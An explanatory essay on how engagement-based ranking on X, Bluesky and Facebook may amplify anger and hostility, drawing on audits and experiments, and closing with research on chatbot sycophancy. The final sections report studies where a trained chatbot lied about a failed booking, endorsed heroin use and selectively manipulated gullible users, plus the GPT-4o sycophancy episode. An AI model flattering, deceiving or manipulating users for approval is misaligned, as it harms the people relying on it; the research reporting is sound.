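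The result depends on a reply counting the same whether it agrees or objects. In a study of 715 X users that Bernstein helped lead, likes and reposts generally went to posts that matched the users' own values, but people often replied to posts that did not, to criticise or argue with them, according to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*. A formula that gives replies ten times the weight of likes therefore gives extra weight to the response that least reliably indicates approval.

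Tom Stafford argues in *The better algorithms of our nature* that if objections count as much as praise, an extreme post can gain from both the people who love it and the people who hate it. Moderate posts may therefore not do best, even if they can win support from both political sides.

X's August weights have the same ten-to-one ratio as the example, so the infuriating post would still score higher, 0.165 to 0.075. But X also subtracts points for predicted dislike. The lead of 0.09 disappears if the user is just 0.21 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on the infuriating post, since 43.2 × 0.0021 is about 0.09. So nobody can tell from the published weights alone whether X's formula favours infuriating posts, because that depends on small probabilities that differ from one user to another. If a user argues every day and never presses the button, the model has plenty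 of evidence that she will reply and very little that she would rather not see such posts.

The penalty is least effective against quarrels between acquaintances, because a reply counts most when the user and the author follow each other. The reply weight is then 20, and the infuriating post scores 0.615 against 0.15 for the other. It would rank lower only if its chance of a "not interested" were more than a percentage point higher.

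A post can also score without any reply, because the August code adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. If the software uses the raw number of seconds, a post predicted to hold someone for ten seconds longer gains as much as one whose predicted chance of a like is 8 percentage points higher. In October 2026 X announced better predictions of viewing time, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* cautions that an outrageous claim may hold attention as well as a useful explanation. Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for leaving out such predictions, arguing that people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share.

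### Why the difference grows at the top

Choosing 50 posts from a few thousand means taking roughly the top 1 or 2 per cent, where a small difference between averages produces a much larger difference in how often each kind of post is chosen. Suppose predicted engagement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and negative posts average 0.2 standard deviations (SD) more than other posts. Most people comparing two posts at random would hardly notice the difference. A cut-off that 1 per cent of the other posts exceed is 2.33 SD above their average but only 2.13 SD above the average of the negative posts, so 1.7 per cent of the negative posts exceed it. Negative posts therefore reach the top group 1.7 times as often.

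The effect is larger if negative posts also vary more, with some that people ignore and some that almost everyone answers. If their spread is 1.2 times as wide, the cut-off is only 1.77 of their own SDs above their average, and they reach the top group 3.8 times as often. The stricter the selection, the greater the advantage:

| Cut-off, as a share of other posts | Average 0.2 SD higher | Average 0.2 SD higher and spread 1.2 times as wide |
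|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Top 1 per cent | 1.7 times | 3.8 times |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 1.9 times | 8.0 times |

If 10 per cent of the candidates are negative, about 16 per cent of those above the 1 per cent cut-off will be negative in the simpler case and 30 per cent in the other.

Spread can matter more than the average. With the wider spread, negative posts would still reach the top 2.6 times as often as positive ones if the averages were equal, and 1.8 times as often if the negative average were 0.2 SD lower. This complicates any inference from Talaga's finding that negative news posts drew fewer reactions on average, because a feed selects from the extremes. But if positive stories usually do poorly and occasionally go viral, as they may have in the data on shared articles, they have the wider spread and ranking would favour them instead.

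The size of the result also depends on assuming a bell curve. Real engagement is usually lopsided, with many posts getting almost nothing and a few getting a great deal. If engagement followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, a 0.2 SD advantage would make negative posts about 1.2 times as common above any cut-off, however strict. Selection would still favour them, but much less than under a bell curve.

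Personalisation adds to the effect, even when users on average engage no more with negative posts than with others. Suppose that half of a platform's users engage with negative posts 0.4 SD more than with other posts, and the other half 0.4 SD less. The average difference is zero, much as it was across the 398 news sites. If the platform ranks separately for each group, negative posts pass the 1 per cent cut-off 2.7 times as often as other posts for the first half and 0.3 times as often for the second, which averages 1.5 times as often. The increase for the first half outweighs the decrease for the second because posts that already rarely pass the cut-off can't pass it much less often. But the same calculation applies to any material that some users engage with more and others less, so it gives no reason to expect negative posts to gain more than other such material.

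### What new behaviour and retraining add

Users' responses to posts become data for later rankings. On X, a user's recent behaviour affects which candidate posts the software collects next time. Engineers also train ranking models on records of past engagement. If a user replies to three insulting posts on Monday, the software may collect more posts like them on Tuesday.

Showing more insults does not by itself strengthen this loop if the model is accurate, because the model estimates the chance of a reply each time a user sees a certain kind of post. Showing twice as many insults may produce twice as many replies, but the chance per showing stays the same, and so does the score.

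The user might change, for example by getting into the habit of arguing. Or the system might lack data about the alternatives. Once it stops showing someone gardening posts, it gets no evidence that they have taken up gardening. X's software sometimes lifts a little-seen post by a small account to around 15th or 16th place, which gives new authors a chance but won't necessarily reveal a user's new interests.

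The loop is also stronger where a platform ranks posts by how many responses they already have. A post near the top then gets more responses partly because of its position, and those responses keep it there.

Feedback between ranking and behaviour makes some engagement data harder to interpret. A 2025 working paper by Yann Algan and colleagues found that angry tweets were more likely to be retweeted. Stafford points out that this may be because people prefer to share anger or because the algorithm puts it in front of them. Raw share counts from a ranked feed can't separate the two explanations. Dividing responses by views, as Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson did, partly solves the problem, though the algorithm still chooses which people see each tweet.

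### Writers learn what works

Rewards also change what people write. For their 2021 paper *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, William Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. When users got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage, they tended to express more of it the next day. The daily effect was small, with outrage rising by about 2 to 3 per cent if the feedback doubled. The researchers also ran experiments with 240 people in which they controlled the rewards, and participants again learned to favour whatever earned approval. That makes it less likely that the Twitter result merely reflected days with more outrageous news.

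Feedback influenced users less in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common. These users seemed to follow their network's norms instead. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage, people who already saw it as normal might therefore change little.

News headlines also became more negative over the same period. For *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (2022), David Rozado and colleagues used language models to label 23 million headlines published between 2000 and 2019 by 47 news outlets popular in the United States. Besides the rise in negativity, they found that the share of headlines expressing anger roughly doubled. The study period begins several years before Facebook had a news feed, so social media may not explain the whole trend. Competition for clicks, political conflict and changes in which stories outlets covered could all have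 contributed, and the study can't separate their effects.

Algan's team found a similar rise in anger between 2013 and 2025 in what politicians and citizens wrote about policy. The same people became angrier over time, so the trend does not merely reflect calm users leaving. Anger on climate policy jumped after 2016. Stafford observes that Twitter finished moving its users to an algorithmic feed in March of that year, but Americans also elected Donald Trump that year, so the timing is only weak evidence that the feed caused the jump.

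There is more direct evidence that people try to write for the formula. Within about a week of the August release, Social Media Today told brands that divisive posts still draw responses but risk large penalties if viewers report them. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* later turned the weights into a list of things to do and avoid, including writing posts whose links people will want to copy. According to Mick, X now labels posts that bait people into replying, which suggests that people do write them.

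Imitation could, in principle, turn a difference of 0.2 SD into a majority of negative posts in five rounds. In the earlier example, a pool that was 10 per cent negative produced a top group that was 16 per cent negative. If writers copied each top group exactly, the next pool would have the same share of negative posts as that group. If the advantage also stayed the same, the next four top groups would be 24, 34, 47 and 59 per cent negative.

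Nothing like this has happened to mainstream news. In Talaga's data from 2020 to 2024, after years of ranking by engagement, only about 13 per cent of news organisations' Facebook posts were negative. Writers respond far more slowly than in the example, and many write for reasons other than engagement. The advantage may also shrink as negative posts become common, if they hold attention partly because they are rare. On many mainstream pages, negative posts may never have had an advantage.

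### Formal models of the loop

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, built a mathematical model of a platform that ranks news by popularity. Each reader has imperfect information about an unknown fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and each news item contains a further signal about it. The model rests on three assumptions about readers. They tend to click on items that match their general view and on items near the top of the list. They "highlight" (like or share) an item only if it is close to what they already believe. People with extreme beliefs are more likely to highlight than moderates.

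The platform adds 1 to an item's popularity for every click and η (eta) for every highlight. Germano and colleagues show that raising η increases engagement, but also leads people to read news that is more polarised and, on average, further from the truth. The best η for the platform is generally high.

In an invented example, 80 moderates click on a moderate article and 20 extremists click on an extreme one. Four of the moderates (5 per cent) and six of the extremists (30 per cent) also highlight their article. If each highlight adds as much to an article's popularity score as η clicks, the scores are 80 + 4η and 20 + 6η. The moderate article wins by 80 to 20 if only clicks count. Once η exceeds 30, the extreme article takes the top position, and some moderates then click on it because it is at the top.

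In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this model with simulations and hundreds of human participants. They gave each reader and article one of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right. A second parameter, λ (lambda), set the degree of personalisation. A click by someone on the right added 1 to an article's popularity on the right, but only 1 − λ on the left and in the centre. At λ = 1, one group's clicks had no effect on the other groups' rankings.

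In the experiment, each person's clicks and highlights changed the list that later participants saw. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared a neutral ranking with one that combined strong personalisation and a strong reward for highlights. People's reading was more extreme and more polarised under the second. Because participants' own choices shaped the ranking, this is better evidence for the feedback loop than a simulation. But the experiment changed both features at once, so only the simulations provide evidence of their separate effects. The highest reward simulated also made a highlight worth 100 clicks, far more than the 12.5 clicks on a post that a reply was worth on X in August 2026.

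Neither model includes negative content. In Germano's model, people highlight only what they agree with, so extreme articles can rise without any angry replies. The models therefore support the claim that engagement ranking can enlarge a small difference in behaviour, but they don't show whether that difference is related to negativity.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a single user, an impulsive self keeps scrolling after a reflective self has had enough. If *p* is the share of items that appeal to impulse, the chance of seeing one more item is *p*, the chance of seeing a second is *p*², and so on. These chances add up to an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items. The average rises steeply when *p* is high, from 9 at *p* = 0.9 to 19 at *p* = 0.95, so an increase of five percentage points can more than double the unwanted part of a session.

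### Whether return visits keep the system honest

Platforms want people to come back, and people who regret an hour of arguing may stay away. A company that optimises for long-term use should therefore learn to penalise content that people regret spending time on. This objection is serious because it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

In the two-selves model, the threat of users leaving can keep a platform from making visits harmful on balance, but it might preserve little of their benefit. Suppose a visit is worth 12 units to the reflective self and each unwanted item subtracts 1. At *p* = 0.9 the visit has a net value of 3. At *p* = 0.95 the net value is −7, and a user who thought about it would stop coming. A platform that cares about return visits would therefore keep *p* below about 0.92, where the net value is zero. But it could keep *p* just below that point, where the user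 gains almost nothing from visiting.

Regret can reduce return visits only if people think about whether to open the app before they do. If they open it out of habit or in response to a notification, regret has no effect. It also has little effect if people feel they can't leave, perhaps because their friends or customers are all on the platform.

Companies may also fail to detect the loss. Suppose a ranking change immediately increases replies but reduces the share of users who are still active a month later from 80 to 79.9 per cent. A company would need about 2.5 million users in each half of a test to detect that drop reliably (with 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent threshold). The largest platforms have enough users, but a team that judges the change after a week will see only the increase in replies. Ten such changes would lose the company about 1 per cent of its users.

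Ordinary tests don't measure how writers react to a change in ranking, because writers write for the whole platform, not for the small group in the test. Germano and colleagues similarly say that academic experiments may miss effects that appear only when an algorithm changes for everyone. A ranking that looks harmless in a month-long trial could therefore encourage harsher writing once the company adopts it, and users in both halves of the next test would see that writing.

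Finally, a company can profit from harmful content even when it measures correctly. Germano and colleagues cite a model by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and co-authors in which a platform funded by advertising gains by showing material that harms users, as long as users who see it spend more time on the platform. Some users may leave, but those who stay see more advertisements. Losing users deters the platform only when the lost visits are worth more than the extra minutes. In the six-week experiment that hid toxic posts, people with the filtered feeds spent less time on the platforms, so over that period at least, the platforms had an incentive to keep showing toxic posts.

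## What audits and experiments on real feeds found

A formula that rewards replies could fill a feed with insults, but only measurements of real feeds can show whether it does. People often conflate three possible effects of engagement-based ranking: more negative posts in the feed, worse moods among users who see them, and changes in what those users think. Studies of live platforms give good evidence that ranking adds angry and hostile posts, and some evidence that people feel worse while reading them. The evidence on attitudes is uneven.

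### More anger, but not more of everything bad

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users, who each installed a browser extension. The extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the average difference between the ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations (SDs).

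| Measure | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 SD |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 SD |
| Out-group hostility expressed by the author | +0.24 SD |
| Strength of partisan leaning | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Anxiety felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
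| Sadness felt by the reader | +0.09 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The increase in expressed anger is close to a medium effect, and the other increases are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time, and sadder about 56% of the time.

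Expressed anger rose about twice as much as sadness. Arousal alone doesn't explain the gap, because anxiety is also a high-arousal emotion and rose no more than sadness. Hostility is a more likely explanation, since expressed anger rose much more among political tweets, by 0.75 SD.

Readers' own politics may have affected how they judged an author's mood, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the text of the tweets. Its ratings gave broadly similar results. The participants were younger than typical Twitter users, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent of the Twitter users in a large national survey.

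Later data from the same platform suggest that an angrier feed doesn't necessarily contain more bad news. During a 2023 experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred users would see in the chronological and ranked feeds. News organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the ranked one. Political activists' share rose from 22 to 27 per cent, and entertainment accounts' share from 42 to 52 per cent. The researchers didn't score the posts for anger, but if the ranked feed was still angrier that summer, much of the anger must have come from people other than journalists.

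Gauthier and colleagues also found that the ranking strongly favours popular posts. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes and 56 comments, compared with 40 likes and 3 comments in the chronological feed. Selection this severe can turn a small average difference between kinds of post into a large one.

In both studies, the feeds differed in content as well as order, because the ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Some of the extra anger may therefore come from those posts, not from moving angry posts by followed accounts to the top. The result is the same for the reader, but an engineer trying to reduce the anger would need to know which part of the system to change.

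Twitter's ranking algorithm also affects the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people discover accounts through the ranked feed and then follow them, and that writers may have learned to produce what the algorithm ranks highly. If so, both feeds contain more anger than they would without the algorithm, and the difference between them understates its full effect.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

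An audit of X can't isolate the effect of predicting engagement, because outsiders don't control the rest of the system. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by writing their own ranking software for Bluesky, which lets outside developers supply feeds. They recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to use one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election.

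One feed was reverse-chronological. For the second, engagement-based feed, the software took the posts that had drawn the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week, then picked those most similar to posts the participant had engaged with before. The researchers designed the third feed, which they called "diversified extremity", to reduce the influence of extreme users.

The engagement-based feed contained more toxic political posts and more moral outrage than the reverse-chronological feed. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, moral outrage and political content rose the most, by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The figure of nearly 80 per cent probably applies only to outrage, because Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives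 a 57.3 per cent increase for political posts after the election. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57.3 per cent increase would have made the engagement-based feed almost 40 per cent political.

The researchers mainly studied content about political groups, morality or emotion. This category includes praise for one's own side and expressions of joy, so an increase in it would be weak evidence of more negativity. The increases in outrage and toxicity are the relevant results, and they are consistent with the Twitter audit even though the platform, year and software were different.

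Brady and colleagues could be surer than Milli's team that engagement ranking caused the difference, because they assigned the feeds at random and knew exactly how each one worked. But their experiment was somewhat less realistic, since their software is a much simpler imitation of the ranking on large platforms and Bluesky's users lean left. The researchers also removed spam, pornography and hate speech before ranking anything, so the experiment can't show whether engagement ranking would have promoted hate speech.

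The third feed changed the ranking only for posts about political or social issues. It lowered the scores of toxic posts and of posts by "super posters", people who post more than five times in 24 hours, and raised the scores of constructive posts. Other posts still competed on predicted engagement. In a pilot before the main study, the researchers used this formula, without the penalty for super posters:

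score = ln(likes) × (0.965*T* + 1.02*C*) / (*T* + *C*)

Here *T* is the estimated probability that a post is toxic and *C* the probability that it is constructive. The formula multiplies a post's score by 0.965 if it is certainly toxic and by 1.02 if it is certainly constructive. Because the formula uses the logarithm of likes, this small difference is enough for a constructive post with about 690 likes to tie with a toxic one that has 1,000.

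In the main experiment, participants with the third feed saw consistently less toxicity and outrage than those with the engagement-based feed. Part of this reduction was built in, because the scoring rule penalised toxic political posts directly, although Kellogg Insight presents it as a result of limiting extreme users, without any instruction to moderate content. A referee who reviewed Brady and colleagues' plan similarly objected that measuring what a feed contains is almost a check on whether the software works as designed. The experiment can't show how much toxicity would have fallen if the researchers had only limited super posters.

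### Whether users want the posts they get

Milli and colleagues collected evidence on whether a ranked feed is angrier because people want angrier posts. For each tweet, they asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, by 0.06 SD, but they valued the political tweets it chose less than those in their chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so for political tweets, users' stated preferences differed from those suggested by their behavior.

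The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

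The improvement had the side effect of showing readers less from the opposing side. Dropping those tweets accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility fell because the simulated feed dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulated feed also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-based one.

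This is what one would expect if people object to hostility mainly when their own side is the target. A platform that asks people what they want may therefore end up with a more pleasant feed that shows them less of the other side. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, so few polite tweets from opponents were available. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets rather than at random, hostility fell sharply and tweets from the reader's own side did not become more common.

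*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study that Bernstein helped lead, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with what they said they valued in life. In September and October 2024, participants installed an extension that collected their ranked and followed-accounts feeds. They also completed a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them.

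Replies might explain the conflict, because participants often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of all interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet they seemed to influence the feed disproportionately. This is plausible because if a reply counts as much as ten likes, as in the formula X published in 2026, and all other interactions were likes, replies would supply about 42 per cent of the points.

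The study is observational, so it can't establish that replying caused the mismatch. The pattern was strongest among Democrats, possibly because the algorithm favoured conservative posts for everyone. Many Democrats would then see a feed that conflicted with their values even if they never replied to anything. In an article for Stuff, the researchers report that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe, and Gauthier and colleagues had found that it promoted conservative posts in 2023.

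Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support to the explanation based on replies. He wrote that the system's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. Bier had access to the company's data, but X hasn't published the evidence behind his statement. Also, a post that conflicts with someone's values isn't always negative. A cheerful post about a traditional wedding could conflict with the values of a reader who cares little for tradition. The study therefore supports a narrower point, that engagement can lead a system away from what people say they care about.

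### Whether people feel worse

The ranked tweets in the Twitter audit made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but readers' emotions rose less than the emotions authors expressed. Readers' anger rose by 0.27 SD, compared with 0.47 SD for expressed anger. People can read an angry tweet without becoming angry, or agree with its author and enjoy it.

Readers also felt happier, by 0.12 SD, the same as the increase in anxiety. Milli and colleagues had correctly predicted the effect on happiness but wrongly predicted that the ranked feed would reduce negative feelings. Together, the results suggest that the ranked feed provokes stronger feelings in general, with anger increasing the most.

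These ratings describe reactions to single tweets, not a person's mood after half an hour of scrolling. The researchers mixed tweets from the two feeds, so anger at one tweet could have carried over to the rating of the next, which might have come from the other feed. That would make the measured difference between the feeds smaller than the true one. But people think more about a tweet they have to rate than one they scroll past, so they may report stronger feelings.

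There is little sign of harm over a longer period. Gauthier and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their lives before and after about seven weeks on an assigned feed. Switching to the ranked feed lowered life satisfaction by 0.03 SD and switching away from it lowered it by 0.01 SD, but neither difference was statistically significant. Life satisfaction also depends on health, money and family, so a feed could often worsen people's moods without measurably changing it. There is evidence that engagement ranking makes people feel worse while they read, but none so far that it makes them less satisfied with their lives.

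After the election, participants in the Bluesky experiment who had the third feed reported enjoying the platform more than those with the engagement-based feed. William Brady told Kellogg Insight that the third feed had not bored people into leaving. But participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so the experiment could hardly have detected such departures and can't show whether a calmer feed keeps people when they are free to leave.

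### Beliefs about other people and behaviour towards them

The Twitter audit also found a short-term effect on attitudes. After reading political tweets from the ranked feed, readers thought worse of the opposing side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better of their own. They answered right after reading each tweet, so the audit can't show whether the effect lasted.

The Bluesky experiment lasted long enough to test for slower changes, mainly in what participants believed about other people. Participants with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much partisans disliked the other side. They saw more posts in which people attacked their political opponents, and may have taken those posts as typical.

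They were also less accurate about whether others found toxic posts acceptable, but the two published summaries disagree about the direction of the error. Kellogg Insight reports that participants thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the opposite, that they underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg's version is more likely to be right because it includes Brady's explanation that participants saw others arguing with whoever posted something toxic and concluded that the network disapproved. It also fits Northwestern's remark that the researchers had not expected the direction of the error, since Brady had earlier theorized that such feeds make extreme views seem more accepted.

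The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared, and hardly anyone in any group engaged with the most divisive content. Kellogg Insight concludes that small groups at the fringes write such posts and supply most of the engagement with them, which the ranking treats as a sign of wider interest. If so, a feed can become more hostile even if most of its readers never respond to hostile posts.

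Experiments on a simulated platform had a different result. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a preprint reporting four preregistered studies with 7,295 people, found that engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured people's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, and this overestimate was associated with stronger intentions to write more of them. But the Bluesky experiment is the better guide to what people do, because a Bluesky user who posts an insult has to deal with the replies, while someone who states an intention on a simulated platform faces no consequences.

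The Bluesky result does not contradict Brady and Crockett's earlier finding that Twitter users express more outrage when it earns them likes and shares. The experiment didn't change the feeds of most people who read the participants' posts, so outrage would have earned participants about as much approval whichever feed they had. None of these studies changed the feeds of a whole community, so they test the argument's claim about selection but not its claim about encouragement.

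### Why one experiment changed opinions and another did not

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with reverse-chronological ones. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they reported that these users engaged less with the platforms and saw substantially different political content. But they detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes over periods of up to three months.

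Gauthier and colleagues did find a change in X users' opinions. They recruited participants through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey by the third week of September. Before the experiment, 76 per cent used X's ranked feed and 24 per cent had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Some people in each group therefore switched feeds, and the researchers could compare them with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

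People who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations (SD) towards conservative positions on an index of policy priorities and current events. For example, 25 per cent of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their engagement rose by 0.14 SD.

Leaving the ranked feed did not undo any of this. The effect on the same index was 0.02 SD, and the reported *p*-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If leaving had reversed the effect of joining, the result would have been about −0.12, far outside that range. A small sample does not explain the lack of an effect, because this comparison had three times as many participants as the other.

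That asymmetry helps to explain the result from Meta. Guess and colleagues only tested switching ranking off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found that switching it off had no effect on opinions. Participants who switched X's ranked feed on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who had used a ranked feed for years would already follow many such accounts, and would keep seeing their posts after turning the ranking off.

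This explanation has good support on X, where the researchers recorded whom people followed, but for Facebook and Instagram it is an inference. The content that Meta's users saw did change substantially, so familiar accounts can't have kept their feeds entirely the same. The platforms also differ. X's ranking promoted conservative posts to Democrats and Republicans alike, whereas a feed that amplified both sides equally might not move average opinion.

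The people who switched on the ranked feed were also unusual, because they had previously chosen the chronological one, which is not X's default. They were older and better educated than the other participants. The results held after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but adjusting for age and education can't rule out the possibility that people who like to control what they see might react more strongly when they switch to a ranked feed.

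Neither experiment found that the choice of feed changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On X, switching the ranked feed on changed an index of affective polarisation and party loyalty by −0.004 SD, and judging by the *p*-value, an increase of more than about 0.03 SD is unlikely. But effects in this field tend to be small. The same peer reviews of the Bluesky plan mention an experiment with 17,635 people that changed affective polarisation by 0.03 to 0.06 SD, which is among the larger effects in the literature. So the X experiment makes a large effect over seven weeks very unlikely, but a slight one could still exist and could add up over years.

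The change in opinions on X is also weak evidence about negativity. The researchers traced it to conservative content and activist accounts, and did not test whether the posts that changed people's minds were angry, so a cheerful feed with the same political slant might have had the same effect.

A better way to test whether hostile posts affect attitudes is to move only those posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) argues that switching to a chronological feed is too diffuse an intervention because it changes many things besides the amount of polarising content. The researchers instead moved posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down within people's X feeds. This changed affective polarisation, which suggests that a feed's hostility can affect how people feel about their opponents even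 when the choice between a ranked and a chronological feed has no measurable effect.

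## When praise and pleasure work better than fear and anger

In the Twitter audit, engagement ranking raised readers' anger about twice as much as their happiness. This supports the fifth premise, that attention-driven systems exploit negative responses more than positive ones, but only for one feed. Chatbots and habit-forming apps may gain more from approval and pleasure. Even on a feed that angers readers, the people who write the posts may be seeking approval.

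### Likes as a reward for writing

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people post for likes in the way that a rat presses a lever for food. According to the theory they borrowed from animal research, an animal that is collecting rewards quickly should act faster, because each idle minute loses it more. Posting again at once takes effort, while waiting means going without likes. A simple formula with both features gives the cost of leaving a time τ between posts:

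cost = *C*/τ + *R*τ

Here *C* is how much the effort matters to the user and *R* is the average rate at which likes arrive. The best gap between posts is τ = √(*C*/*R*), so it halves if likes arrive four times as fast.

The researchers fitted a learning model based on this trade-off to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than one without learning. When their rate of likes was high, Instagram users' gaps between posts were about 18 per cent, or roughly eight hours, shorter, and forum users' gaps were 8 to 18 per cent shorter. To test whether likes were the cause, the researchers had 176 people post memes during a 25-minute session and changed the number of likes halfway through. People waited about 11 per cent longer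 between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

The study measures how often people post, not what they post, and photographs of gardens and outfits differ greatly from political insults. The link to anger depends on Brady and Crockett's finding that likes and shares encourage outrage on Twitter. If both results hold, an insulting post can please its writer by winning approval from allies and also upset its target, and the platform gains from both reactions.

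Disapproval may be worse than praise at shaping what people write. Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which users whose posts got bad ratings went on to write worse posts, although learning theory predicts they would write better ones.

### Why a thumbs-up selects for flattery

Chatbot makers can use approval from users as a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes scoring a model's answers with several reward signals at once. If one signal is users' thumbs-up ratings, the kinds of answers that earn them become more common. This can lead to excessive agreement and flattery, which researchers call "sycophancy".

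Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding. Sixty per cent of users in his position would approve of an answer saying that he did what was right for him, and 50 per cent would approve of one saying that he should apologise. A model trained only to maximise approval would always give the first answer, although half the users would have been happy with the second. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of the flattering answer by:

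e^((0.60 − 0.50)/β)

With β at 0.05, this comes to about 7.4, so a model that used to give the two answers equally often would now flatter the man 88 per cent of the time.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why people might approve of bad answers. People like having their views confirmed, they rate an answer before they see its consequences, and they can't see everything the chatbot did. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

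Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot told a chef who had once overdosed that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. When a booking system failed, the chatbot told the customer that the table was reserved, because the customer couldn't see the error message and tended to rate bad news poorly.

In another version, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, and the model could read notes about each user. It learned to behave well with nearly everyone and to manipulate the rest. One test case was a chef who had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model offered to help him find the causes of his anger, but when they described him as gullible, it flattered him by saying that his staff and family were weak and incompetent.

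Williams and colleagues found this hard to prevent. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change.

All of these users were language models, and the researchers had written their tastes into the instructions. The experiments therefore show that training can single out such people if they exist, but not how many there are. Even 2 per cent of ChatGPT's users would be 10 million people, based on the 500 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

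### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

That statement followed an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the chatbot had become noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, so the role of the ratings is suspected but not proven.

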